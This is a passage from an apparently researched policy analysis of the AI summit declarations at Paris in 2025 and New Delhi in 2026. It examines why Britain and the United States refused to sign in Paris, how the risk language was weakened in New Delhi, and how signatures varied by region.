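Britain gave few reasons for refusing to sign. A government spokesperson said that it had agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security and the challenge AI poses to it (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street added that the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025).

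The security complaint is understandable because Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and co-chaired the one in Seoul, and the Paris statement dropped the warnings that both had produced. A British government source quoted by PYMNTS drew the same contrast with the 2023 summit and complained that Britain had been unable to amend specific language. The statement covers only civil uses of AI, which rules out a passage on military systems, but it could still have mentioned terrorists misusing an ordinary commercial model.

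Britain's complaint about governance is weaker, because the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain was proud of, left each country to write its own policy and was hardly more practical than the Paris statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. One person close to the British government suggested to the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is much closer to the American objection. The official explanation did not include that objection, though a text can be vague in one paragraph and restrictive in another.

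### What ministers told Parliament

Members of Parliament and peers tried for several months to learn more. One asked whether the government intended to suggest any amendments to the declaration. A science minister, Vallance (2025), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* on 26 February. He repeated the spokesperson's reasons almost word for word and did not mention amendments.

Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, went a little further on 7 March. She wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025) that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but that the negotiators had not agreed on every part. On the day of the refusal, she had said there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025).

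The most direct attempt came in the House of Lords on 29 April, when Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked Vallance which words the government had wanted to remove. According to the official record, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), Vallance offered to write to her with "the precise details" and then praised the AI Security Institute. He did not correct her assumption that Britain wanted words removed, although the official reasons suggest that it wanted words added. Another Liberal Democrat, Lord Clement-Jones, asked whether Britain was going backwards after signing in Seoul, and Vallance replied that it was "most certainly not".

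The government was still giving its original explanation in July, when Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, sent it to a peer who had asked about Paris earlier that month. In these answers, no minister identified a phrase that Britain had tried to add or delete.

### The agreements Britain did sign

According to Clark, Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce. These agreements help distinguish the British position from the American one. If the accounts of American objections are right, the United States objected partly to environmental language. Britain evidently had no such objection, or not one strong enough to stop it signing an agreement on sustainability the same day.

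### From safety to security

Three days after the refusal, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, how attackers could use it to break into computer systems, and how it could undermine human control. Attackers could get around the safeguards on every model the institute had tested. Kyle thought it "almost certain" that the capabilities relevant to national security would continue to improve.

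Kyle then said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". This was blunter than anything in the summit texts, and the Bletchley Declaration referred only to a "potential" for catastrophic harm. Kyle could be more direct because he was speaking only for himself and his government and did not need wording that China or Brazil would accept. Still, the UK would not have sent a minister to Munich to say this if it had refused to sign in Paris because it thought the dangers were exaggerated.

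Kyle (2025) used slightly calmer terms in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on 24 February. He did not use the word "catastrophic", but he repeated the warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

Some people saw the new name as a retreat from safety. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. The only real addition was a team to study criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse.

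The press release added that the institute would not work on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle's letter explained that other parts of his department dealt with bias. But Vance had attacked ideological bias and censorship three days before the announcement, and the British wording may have been chosen to reassure him. Even if it was, the institute's work on weapons and loss of control is real.

### Was Britain following Washington?

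Many people suspected that Britain had refused because the US had. Tennison told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether the government objected to any part of the statement or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Damian Collins, a former technology minister, wrote that whatever the official reason, the refusal looked like an attempt to show sympathy for the Trump administration's "deregulatory zeal" without offering a way forward. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, told the BBC that it cautiously welcomed the decision to refuse, partly because doing so kept open the chance to work closely with "our US partners".

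The British government repeatedly denied that its refusal was about the United States. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesperson told the BBC. The next morning Alex Norris, a minister, said that Britain made decisions "based on what's best for the British people", according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025). City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that the prime minister's spokesperson claimed the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". This is hard to believe, because the American objections had been in the news since the day before.

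The order of events is fairly clear.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| The week before the summit | Transformer publishes the draft. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, says that if the US declines, Britain should "strongly consider" declining too |
| 10 February | Axios reports that the US is unlikely to sign. After the American objections become public, Kyle says Britain is still "in negotiations" and calls the US an "unignorable force" |
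| 11 February, before the leaders' session | News reports suggest that neither country will sign the text as it stands |
| 11 February, morning | Vance gives his speech |
| 11 February, 13:54 | The Press Association reports that Britain appears not to have signed. Downing Street will not comment on "live" discussions |
| 11 February, 16:54 | The Press Association reports the official British reasons |

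The Bangkok Post's *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* contains the reports from before the leaders' session, and LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) contains the early afternoon one. Journalists were already predicting the British refusal when Vance began his speech, so the speech can't have prompted it. The American position may have, since it was public first. But two governments with separate objections might also have held out until the last day, so the order of events is only weak evidence that the American position influenced Britain.

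Negotiators left the safety paragraph unchanged between 30 January and 11 February. If Britain asked for stronger language on security in that period, it did not get it, which would fit the source's complaint that Britain could not amend the wording. Britain may also not have asked for much. The government could answer its critics by publishing the sentences that it proposed and France rejected. It has not done so, perhaps to spare the hosts. Storyfa reported that a spokesman had denied any concern about upsetting France, but governments rarely publish each other's negotiating positions.

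Keir Starmer, the prime minister, did not go to Paris and sent Kyle instead. The official explanation was domestic business. International Intrigue passed on a rumour that he stayed away to avoid getting caught between Washington and the EU, which carries little weight without a source. But Britain did face that dilemma. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him while also moving closer to the EU.

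*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, the other RUSI commentary, interprets the refusal more kindly. It points to Britain's continued spending on AI safety research and suggests that Britain may have been willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Kyle's speech in Munich supports this interpretation. But Australia, Canada and Japan had signed the same warnings at Bletchley and Seoul, and they still accepted the Paris statement, which did not mention those risks. Britain itself also signed the very cautiously worded New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did the US.

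The most likely explanation is that Britain had a genuine complaint about security but might well have signed anyway if the United States had been ready to. The American refusal meant that Britain would not be alone in refusing, and it made signing more awkward. This is an inference from the timing and from Britain's record, and no document or named official confirms it.

### Reactions to the refusals

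Macron answered Vance from the same stage. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, although he also promised to cut red tape, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Vance heard neither of them because he had left after his own speech. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that Vance's speech was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. McBride thought Vance was telling Europeans that they were not the ones making the decisions.

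*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, praised Vance's speech as a rejection of European regulation and of the precautionary principle. That principle holds that governments should restrict a technology until its safety is reasonably clear. It covers much more than catastrophic risk, and the institute's complaints included limits on free speech.

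British critics worried mostly about the country's reputation. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, told the BBC that the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* noted that many people saw the refusal as a reversal, given the Labour Party's earlier plans to regulate AI. Asked about Britain's standing abroad, Clark said the country remained a close partner of France and an eager participant in future summits.

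Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital thought the whole argument was about the wrong thing. He told Computer Weekly that he had seen many government events end in "statements and handshakes and warm words", and that the ones that matter produce institutions and money. He had in mind projects such as Current AI, a public-interest AI partnership launched at the summit with $400 million. Its backers included the French government, Google and several foundations.

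In a commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that governments should move the most serious risks from the summits' general agenda to a separate process on security. He argued that the US would find this easier to accept because it would concern only the most advanced models and would not need broad regulation across society. He thought it would be a mistake for India to try to combine extreme risks, faster AI development and inclusion at the next summit, since the result would be confused and watered down. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

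## New Delhi, February 2026: the United States, China and Russia sign together

The New Delhi Declaration has more endorsers than any earlier summit text and the mildest wording on risk. The United States and Britain endorsed it a year after refusing to sign in Paris. China also endorsed it, as did Russia and Iran, which had signed none of the earlier texts. Most of the declaration is about spreading AI and its benefits, and a government could endorse it without accepting that advanced AI is dangerous.

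### Seven pillars

India gave each of the summit's seven pillars its own working group, and the declaration has a short section on each pillar. In most sections, the endorsers agree on something general, for instance that workers need new skills, and then take note of an initiative from the summit. The table uses the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Pillar | Initiative | What the endorsers do | How they describe it |
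|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note of it | "voluntary and non-binding" |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses for other countries to copy | Take note of it | "voluntary" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools and benchmarks | Recognize its development | "voluntary and non-binding" |
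| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note of it | "voluntary and collaborative" |
| Access for social empowerment | An unnamed platform for sharing knowledge and practices | Take note of its development | "voluntary and collaborative" |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling, and a playbook on workforce development | Take note of them | "voluntary" (the principles only) |
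| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles, and a playbook on AI infrastructure | Recognize that the principles "would guide us"; take note of the playbook | "Voluntary"; "a reference resource" |

Taking note of an initiative is a much weaker step than joining it. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter in the first row. Most of the governments that took note of the charter therefore did not endorse it.

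The endorsers promise very little action of their own. They "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty", and they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". It would be hard to show that a government had broken either promise. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, similarly criticizes the declaration as a set of principles without accountability mechanisms and calls for the UN's Global Dialogue to supply them.

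Beyond its omissions on safety, the declaration does not mention human rights, the United Nations or any of the three earlier summits, and it does not use the word "governance". Singh and colleagues describe it as centred on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance", but the words "inclusive" and "ethical" do not appear in it either.

The New Delhi declaration does not mention the earlier summits, whereas the Paris statement commended those at Bletchley and Seoul. A country that signed only in New Delhi has therefore not accepted the Bletchley warning, directly or by reference.

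### The clause on "potential security aspects"

The only passage in the New Delhi declaration resembling a warning is half a sentence in the section on secure and trusted AI. It looks much like a sentence in the Bletchley declaration, which comes directly after the reference to catastrophic harm in the UK Government text. Both contain the phrase "deepening our understanding of", but the surrounding words are very different.

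| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "we affirm that" | "Noting that" |
| What governments should understand better | "these potential risks" and "actions to address them" | "the potential security aspects" |
| How pressing this is | "especially urgent" | "remains important" |

At Bletchley, "these potential risks" clearly included catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. The New Delhi endorsers did not define "security aspects", which could cover terrorists using a model to build a weapon or only hackers breaking into one. The rest of that sentence in the declaration refers to "security in AI systems", which suggests ordinary cybersecurity. As remedies, the endorsers recognize "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation".

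The resemblance may be a coincidence, since diplomatic texts often mention deepening understanding. But the word "remains" implies that the matter had been called important before, and negotiators often reuse old wording. If they did start from the Bletchley sentence, they removed its references to risks, urgency and the need for action.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "frontier", "catastrophic", "severe", "harm" or "control". The Washington think tank CEPA noticed that "risk" and "safety" are missing too, which makes this the first summit text without either word. Even the short safety paragraph in the Paris Statement used both.

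Participants in New Delhi discussed catastrophic risk, but the declaration did not mention it. Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report at the summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, contrasted these forecasts with the "notably mild" declaration. Delegates discussed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at length at side events, but political and industry leaders hardly mentioned them in their main public discussions, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026).

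Singh and colleagues report that thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised findings on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. By contrast, companies at Seoul had promised not to deploy models whose risks they could not keep below a threshold.

### From "safe" to "secure"

Less of the New Delhi negotiation is public than of the Paris one. The earliest public draft is from 10 February, when the wording was already almost final.

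The EU's part took under five weeks, less than half the time it took for Paris. On 15 January the Council's secretariat notified national officials, who were due to meet a week later, that the Commission intended to enter discussions (Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026)). On 18 February the member states' ambassadors agreed without debate that their governments would vote on the declaration in writing, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026).

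DGA Group, an international consultancy, gives the fullest account of what changed. It reports that a planned "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations, that the final text lacks the word "inclusivity", and that the EU withheld support from some initiatives. It attributes the softer wording to "external pressure" but does not name a government.

The draft in the Council of the European Union papers of 10 February already uses the name "Trusted AI Commons", so any renaming took place before then. No public document seems to contain the old name, but some circumstantial evidence supports DGA's account. Singh and colleagues call the working group responsible for the Commons "Safe and Trusted AI", while the corresponding section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Someone evidently wanted to keep "safe" out of the declaration, and the same person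 or government may well have objected to "safety" in the name of the Commons.

The project itself changed less than its name. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, describes the Commons as an open repository of "technical AI safety resources", including benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). A safety institute would use all of these. The repository had not yet launched publicly when DGA published its account.

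The words "inclusivity", "inclusive" and "inclusion" do not appear in the declaration or the draft of 10 February, even though inclusivity was a central theme of Modi's speech. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that government posters around Delhi declared that AI stands for "ALL INCLUSIVE". Singh and colleagues list "inclusion" among the working groups, but the declaration has "access for social empowerment" in its place.

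The United States is the most likely source of both changes. It had reportedly objected to the language on inclusivity in Paris, and its officials had criticized the focus on safety at two summits in a row. Alternatively, India may have removed the words before anyone asked, because it wanted American support. No named official has confirmed either explanation in the sources that describe the talks.

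The report about the EU is the hardest to check. According to DGA, the EU thought that some of the initiatives duplicated work already under way at the UN, but DGA does not identify them. The European Commission's announcement, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), mentions no reservations. The record of the ambassadors' meeting mentions none either, although it notes statements by member states on several other items. A government could have added a reservation in the later written vote, as Italy did before the Paris summit. The EU may also not have needed one, because taking note of an initiative does not commit anyone to support it.

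### A day's delay

India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February, but that day its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, postponed it until Saturday. He told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that India was "just trying to maximise the number", according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. The declaration had more than 70 signatories, and he hoped for more than 80.

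The minister's explanation for the delay seems to be true, although such delays often mean that governments are still arguing over the text. The wording had hardly changed since the Council of the European Union circulated it a week earlier, but the number of endorsers kept rising. Around midday on Saturday, Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries* (2026) cited government sources saying that the US, Britain and 78 other countries had endorsed the declaration. It was still unpublished that afternoon, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. By the time India released it, it had 88 endorsers.

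### How the United States could sign

On the day of the delay, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day, the United States was listed as a signatory to the declaration.

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) uses "global governance" to mean bureaucracies and centralized control. Kratsios argued that governance "must be local" because it should reflect the needs of particular people. He wanted rules for particular uses and sectors of AI, and accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The New Delhi Declaration creates no rules and no institution with authority over a government, so the US could endorse it without accepting anything Kratsios had rejected.

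Some of the declaration's phrases are close to ones Kratsios used. He said that policy frameworks to "safeguard the public interest" were needed for people to trust AI, and the endorsers recognize frameworks "promoting the public interest". They also recognize "industry-led voluntary measures", while he announced work on "industry-led" standards for AI agents. Their promise to respect national sovereignty resembles his defense of national self-determination. It is not clear who proposed these phrases, and other governments like them too, but American officials would have found little to object to.

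Brookings suggests more broadly that the signature "might reveal some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", even though the administration rejects binding international rules and new governing bodies. This is probably right, but the lack of legal force can't have been enough, because the same administration refused to sign the Paris Statement, which was also non-binding. The content had changed too. The Paris signatories had recommitted themselves to the UN's dialogue and scientific panel and had promised to make AI inclusive and sustainable. The New Delhi text has none of this, and it deals with the environment mainly as a question of energy efficiency.

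The United States also had commercial and strategic reasons to please the hosts. Kratsios came to sell American technology. He told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best available systems, and that building everything at home was unrealistic. He announced help with financing, a program to combine American products with those of local companies, and a "Tech Corps" of volunteers within the Peace Corps. Fortune (2026) reported that during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips, after friction with the United States over India's purchases of Russian oil.

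The United States and India signed a separate declaration on Friday, promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). It probably mattered more to Washington than India's main declaration, which had some 90 endorsers. Refusing to endorse the main declaration the next day would have spoiled the occasion for no obvious benefit.

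Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. She is right that the declaration makes almost no demands on companies. But the signature alone does not prove this, since the US also signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which included outside evaluations and thresholds, under a different president.

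Kratsios played down the dangers of AI more than Vance had in Paris. He said that focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks" inhibits competition, protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had held back for decades out of fear. He did not say which risks he considered speculative, so he may or may not have meant the risks from weapons and loss of control that the US had recognised in Seoul. He praised the summits for moving from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but worried that the change was mostly "cosmetic".

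The European Commission said almost the opposite that same Friday, announcing that its endorsement reaffirmed its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Neither side misrepresented the declaration, which leaves governance out and so allowed both to sign.

### Britain's return

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaints about the Paris text, because the New Delhi Declaration is weaker on both global governance and national security. It does not discuss governance, and its reference to "potential security aspects" is much vaguer than anything Britain could have been asking for a year earlier.

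Singh and colleagues treat the British and American signatures as a sign that India succeeded in balancing different approaches to AI. This describes the diplomacy fairly, but it does not explain why Britain accepted a text with more serious versions of the same faults.

Britain may have signed because the New Delhi text refers to "security" instead of "safety", the same change Britain made when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But the text gives security only half a sentence, a small concession to a government that had held out over the subject.

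Britain may also have privately found the Paris text too restrictive. That objection would not apply to the New Delhi text, which imposes no restrictions.

The American position probably mattered more than either. Because the US was willing to sign, Britain no longer had to choose between it and its European partners, and refusing would have left Britain the only G7 member outside the declaration. This fits the view that Britain might have signed in Paris too if the US had been ready to, but does not prove it, because Britain also had its own good reasons to stay on friendly terms with India.

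Britain's signature also does not show that it had stopped worrying about catastrophic risk. Shortly before the summit, it had released the new International AI Safety Report, which discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not mention such thresholds.

### China's small delegation

China endorsed the declaration, but Perrigo, reporting from Delhi for TIME, called the country "all but absent" from the summit. Its delegation was smaller than the one it sent to Paris and made fewer speeches and announcements, according to IAPS. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation. China's representative at Bletchley had held the same rank in the same ministry, but the vice premier it sent to Paris was much more senior.

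The summit coincided with the Chinese New Year, which may explain much of this. Strategic rivalry with India probably played a part too, since China had little interest in making an Indian summit look important. IAPS cites reports from before the summit that China intended to observe and learn without dominating the discussion. Chinese media largely treated the event as India's attempt to improve its position in AI, and commentators pointed to India's shortages of energy and highly skilled researchers.

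Chen said little that was new, promoting the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, international cooperation and open-source AI, and mentioning the next World AI Conference in Shanghai. Chen did not mention the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a rival international body that China had announced at the previous conference.

The declaration suited China well enough. The endorsers want AI resources to be affordable for all countries, speak favourably of open-source applications "where appropriate" and respect national sovereignty. DGA found the absence of Chinese companies odd, because they dominate the market for open models and developing countries want cheap ones. The declaration also omits thresholds and shared tests, the parts of the Seoul ministers' statement that seem most likely to have bothered Beijing.

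The New Delhi declaration omits the role for the UN that China had praised in Paris. China signed anyway, as it had signed the Bletchley declaration, which also lacked one. Chinese officials care about the UN's role, but evidently not enough to refuse to sign over it.

### Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine on one list

The Indian foreign ministry lists Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel among the states that endorsed the declaration. Russia and Ukraine were at war when they endorsed it, and Iran does not recognise Israel.

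The procedure made it easier for enemies to sign the same declaration. India gathered endorsements over several days and accepted more after the summit, so a government could join without appearing beside an enemy or negotiating with one. On 18 February, the EU's ambassadors passed the declaration without debate. They also discussed new sanctions against Russia that day, but could not agree on them and had to resume two days later.

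The wording also made the declaration easier to sign. IAPS describes it as largely aspirational language drawn from past UN resolutions, and most governments are used to voting for such phrases alongside their adversaries. The declaration does not mention war, surveillance, sanctions or export controls, and India would probably have lost some signatures if it had.

Russia and Iran may have seen an advantage in the text. Both are under Western sanctions, and the declaration supports access to AI resources for "all countries". A Russian or Iranian diplomat could quote that phrase in an argument about restrictions, although the declaration does not call for lifting them. The language on respect for national sovereignty would also have appealed to both governments, which resent outside criticism. These motives are inferred from the wording, and reluctance to be left out would explain the signatures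 almost as well.

Russia's and Iran's views on catastrophic risk remain unknown. Neither government has signed a summit text that mentions it, and the New Delhi Declaration did not require them to take a position. Israel and Ukraine had accepted the warnings at Bletchley and Seoul, and by signing in New Delhi they neither repeated nor withdrew that acceptance. The list of signatories is therefore not evidence that the four governments share a view of the dangers of AI.

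Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told Perrigo that full global consensus on how to govern AI was "a far cry from reality". Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that a wide consensus would achieve much, because companies develop frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Other governments have little leverage over either country. On that view, the American and Chinese signatures matter far more than the other 90. In New Delhi the two countries agreed only that the "potential security aspects" deserve more study.

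## Gulf states and the Global South across the four summits

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. No Gulf state is on the later Paris list. Oman signed for the first time in New Delhi, and Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain have never signed any of the declarations.

Only a handful of countries in Africa and Latin America signed the two early texts that warn of severe harm, while many more signed the later texts that leave it out. Poorer countries may worry less about such harm, or they may not have been asked to sign, because the hosts offered the early texts to a small group.

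### The Gulf states and Paris

Saudi Arabia attended the Paris summit but did not sign its declaration. Its delegation at the opening included Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, and the Saudi ambassador to France, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025) reports that Alghamdi told one session that the kingdom had presented a "pioneering model" for governing AI regionally and globally. Neither Saudi nor French officials seem to have explained why Saudi Arabia did not sign.

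The wording of the Paris statement does little to explain why Saudi Arabia did not sign it. Saudi Arabia had already accepted environmental language at Seoul, which weakens the theory that, as an oil exporter, it may have been wary of a text about sustainability. Ministers there asked developers to consider AI's use of energy and other resources, and they listed climate change among "the world's greatest challenges". The Seoul text also refers to human rights law. The Paris paragraph on governance adds humanitarian law, gender equality and consumer protection, but no Saudi official is known to have objected to any of them.

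The UN's role was probably not the obstacle either. The Paris signatories backed a Global Dialogue on AI governance, and Saudi Arabia later announced that its communications minister would lead a delegation to it in Geneva in July 2026 (Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue*, 2026).

The official lists disagree about whether the UAE signed. If it did withdraw, a quarrel with France is an unlikely reason. On 6 February, four days before the summit opened, the Emirati president met Macron in Paris, and they attended a ceremony for a new agreement on AI cooperation. They also discussed investment in a one-gigawatt AI campus in France (Rose, 2025, *President Sheikh Mohamed meets Emmanuel Macron in Paris to discuss AI collaboration*).

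Relations stayed warm after the summit. On 17 February the two foreign ministers welcomed the agreement, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Conversation between Jean-Noël Barrot and his Emirati counterpart* (2025). The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strategic partnership focused on future* describes later talks that referred to a "shared ambition of becoming strategic partners in AI" and to another large Emirati investment in France.

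The UAE's absence from the signatories may have a more mundane explanation. The UAE opened its own World Governments Summit in Dubai on 11 February, the day France released the statement. The crown princes of Abu Dhabi and Dubai were there, according to Dubai Protocol's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid* (2025). The UAE's representative in Paris, whose identity is unclear, may have lacked the authority to sign, or the French may have assumed after the bilateral agreement that the UAE would join. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the friendly relations better than a deliberate snub does.

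The United States may also have influenced both Gulf governments. They want to build very large data centres, which need advanced American chips, and the US government controls the export of those chips. American companies are also partners, and Microsoft, for example, invested in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in 2024. Saudi Arabia and the UAE therefore had a reason not to sign when the United States was refusing to, especially as staying off the list did them almost no harm.

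This is an inference from their interests and the pattern of signatures, and no Gulf official seems to have made the connection in public. One weakness is that Japan, India and Singapore also rely on American chips, yet all three signed. Saudi Arabia also does not simply follow Washington on AI governance. It planned to send ministers to the same UN dialogue that Kratsios, the American delegate, had attacked in New Delhi. The American position is a plausible part of the explanation for Saudi Arabia, but for the UAE, a mistake or a missed deadline seems at least as likely.

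### The Gulf states in New Delhi

Alghamdi also represented Saudi Arabia in New Delhi, according to News On AIR's *SDAIA President Dr. Abdullah Alghamdi to represent Saudi Arabia* (2026). His government did not sign at one summit he attended but did at another, so a change of representative does not explain the difference. The delegation planned to present projects from Vision 2030, the Saudi programme for diversifying the economy.

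The UAE sent the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi to lead UAE delegation* described the summit's sessions as aimed at "shaping global frameworks" for AI governance, an aim close to what the American delegation had come to oppose. The UAE presumably saw little conflict between that aim and its American partnerships, and the declaration did not require it to choose between them.

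The Gulf governments also had money to invest. EnterpriseAM's *New Delhi Declaration*, a business report, names the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Oman among the signatories. It puts the investment pledges for Indian AI infrastructure at $250 billion and describes them as an opportunity for the region's energy companies and infrastructure funds. Endorsing India's declaration was an easy courtesy for any government hoping to take part in that investment.

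The absence of Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain is largely unexplained. None of them is on Britain's pre-Bletchley list of governments or its list of Seoul participants, so they had no obvious chance to sign the early texts. Paris and New Delhi were much more open. Oman had also been absent from the earlier summits but endorsed the Indian text, which suggests that the other three could have done so if they had wanted to.

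### Israel, the Philippines and Türkiye

Israel, the Philippines and Türkiye also signed at Bletchley and Seoul but not in Paris. None of them seems to have given a reason, and it is unclear whether they sent anyone with the authority to sign.

One phrase in the Paris Statement might have mattered to Israel. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the participants call for a global reflection on AI that includes "respect of international laws including humanitarian law". Humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and in February 2025 Israel was defending its conduct of the war in Gaza before the International Court of Justice. The Seoul ministers had cited human rights law and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but not humanitarian law. The New Delhi Declaration, which Israel endorsed, mentions none of these. But the Paris Statement covers only civil uses of AI,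 and no Israeli official is known to have complained about the phrase, so it may not have mattered.

The Philippines' decision not to sign is harder to explain from the text. As a developing country, it might have been expected to like the passages on access and capacity-building, and it had attended the Seoul summit. An administrative reason, such as not getting approval in time, seems more likely than an objection to the wording.

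Both countries rely on the United States for military support, as do the Gulf states, and this may have made it easier for them not to sign. American influence does not fully explain these absences, however, because almost every American ally in Europe signed in Paris, as did Japan, South Korea and Australia.

Türkiye does not fit that explanation, because it is also missing from the New Delhi list, which includes the United States. Its relations with India worsened in 2025 after it backed Pakistan in a brief conflict with India. This may be why it did not endorse the New Delhi text, but it cannot explain Türkiye's absence from the earlier Paris list. Nothing suggests that Türkiye has changed its mind about the severe risks it recognised at Seoul.

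### Signatories by region

The figures below come from the official lists, with the Ministerial Statement as the Seoul text and the 61-country list for Paris.

| Region | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| South Asia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Southeast Asia | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
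| Central Asia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All signatory countries | 28 | 27 | 61 | 90 |

The Élysée list of 11 February would give slightly different figures for Paris: one Gulf state, seven African countries and four from Latin America.

The number of African signatories quadrupled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but African countries' share of all signatories rose only from 11 to 13 per cent. The share from Latin America and the Caribbean rose from 7 to 14 per cent. Even in New Delhi, only 12 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the text.

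Three of the eight African countries that signed in Paris, Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti and Nigeria, did not endorse the New Delhi Declaration, while seven newcomers did: Botswana, Ethiopia, the Gambia, Mauritius, Mozambique, Seychelles and Tanzania. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African countries to have signed at all four summits, and Chile is the only Latin American country to have done so.

Hosts seem to be most successful at attracting signatories from their own regions. France gained mostly European signatures, and India brought in Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka, none of which had signed an earlier summit declaration. Afghanistan and Pakistan are the only South Asian countries missing from the New Delhi list. Four of the five Central Asian states also endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

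### Who is missing

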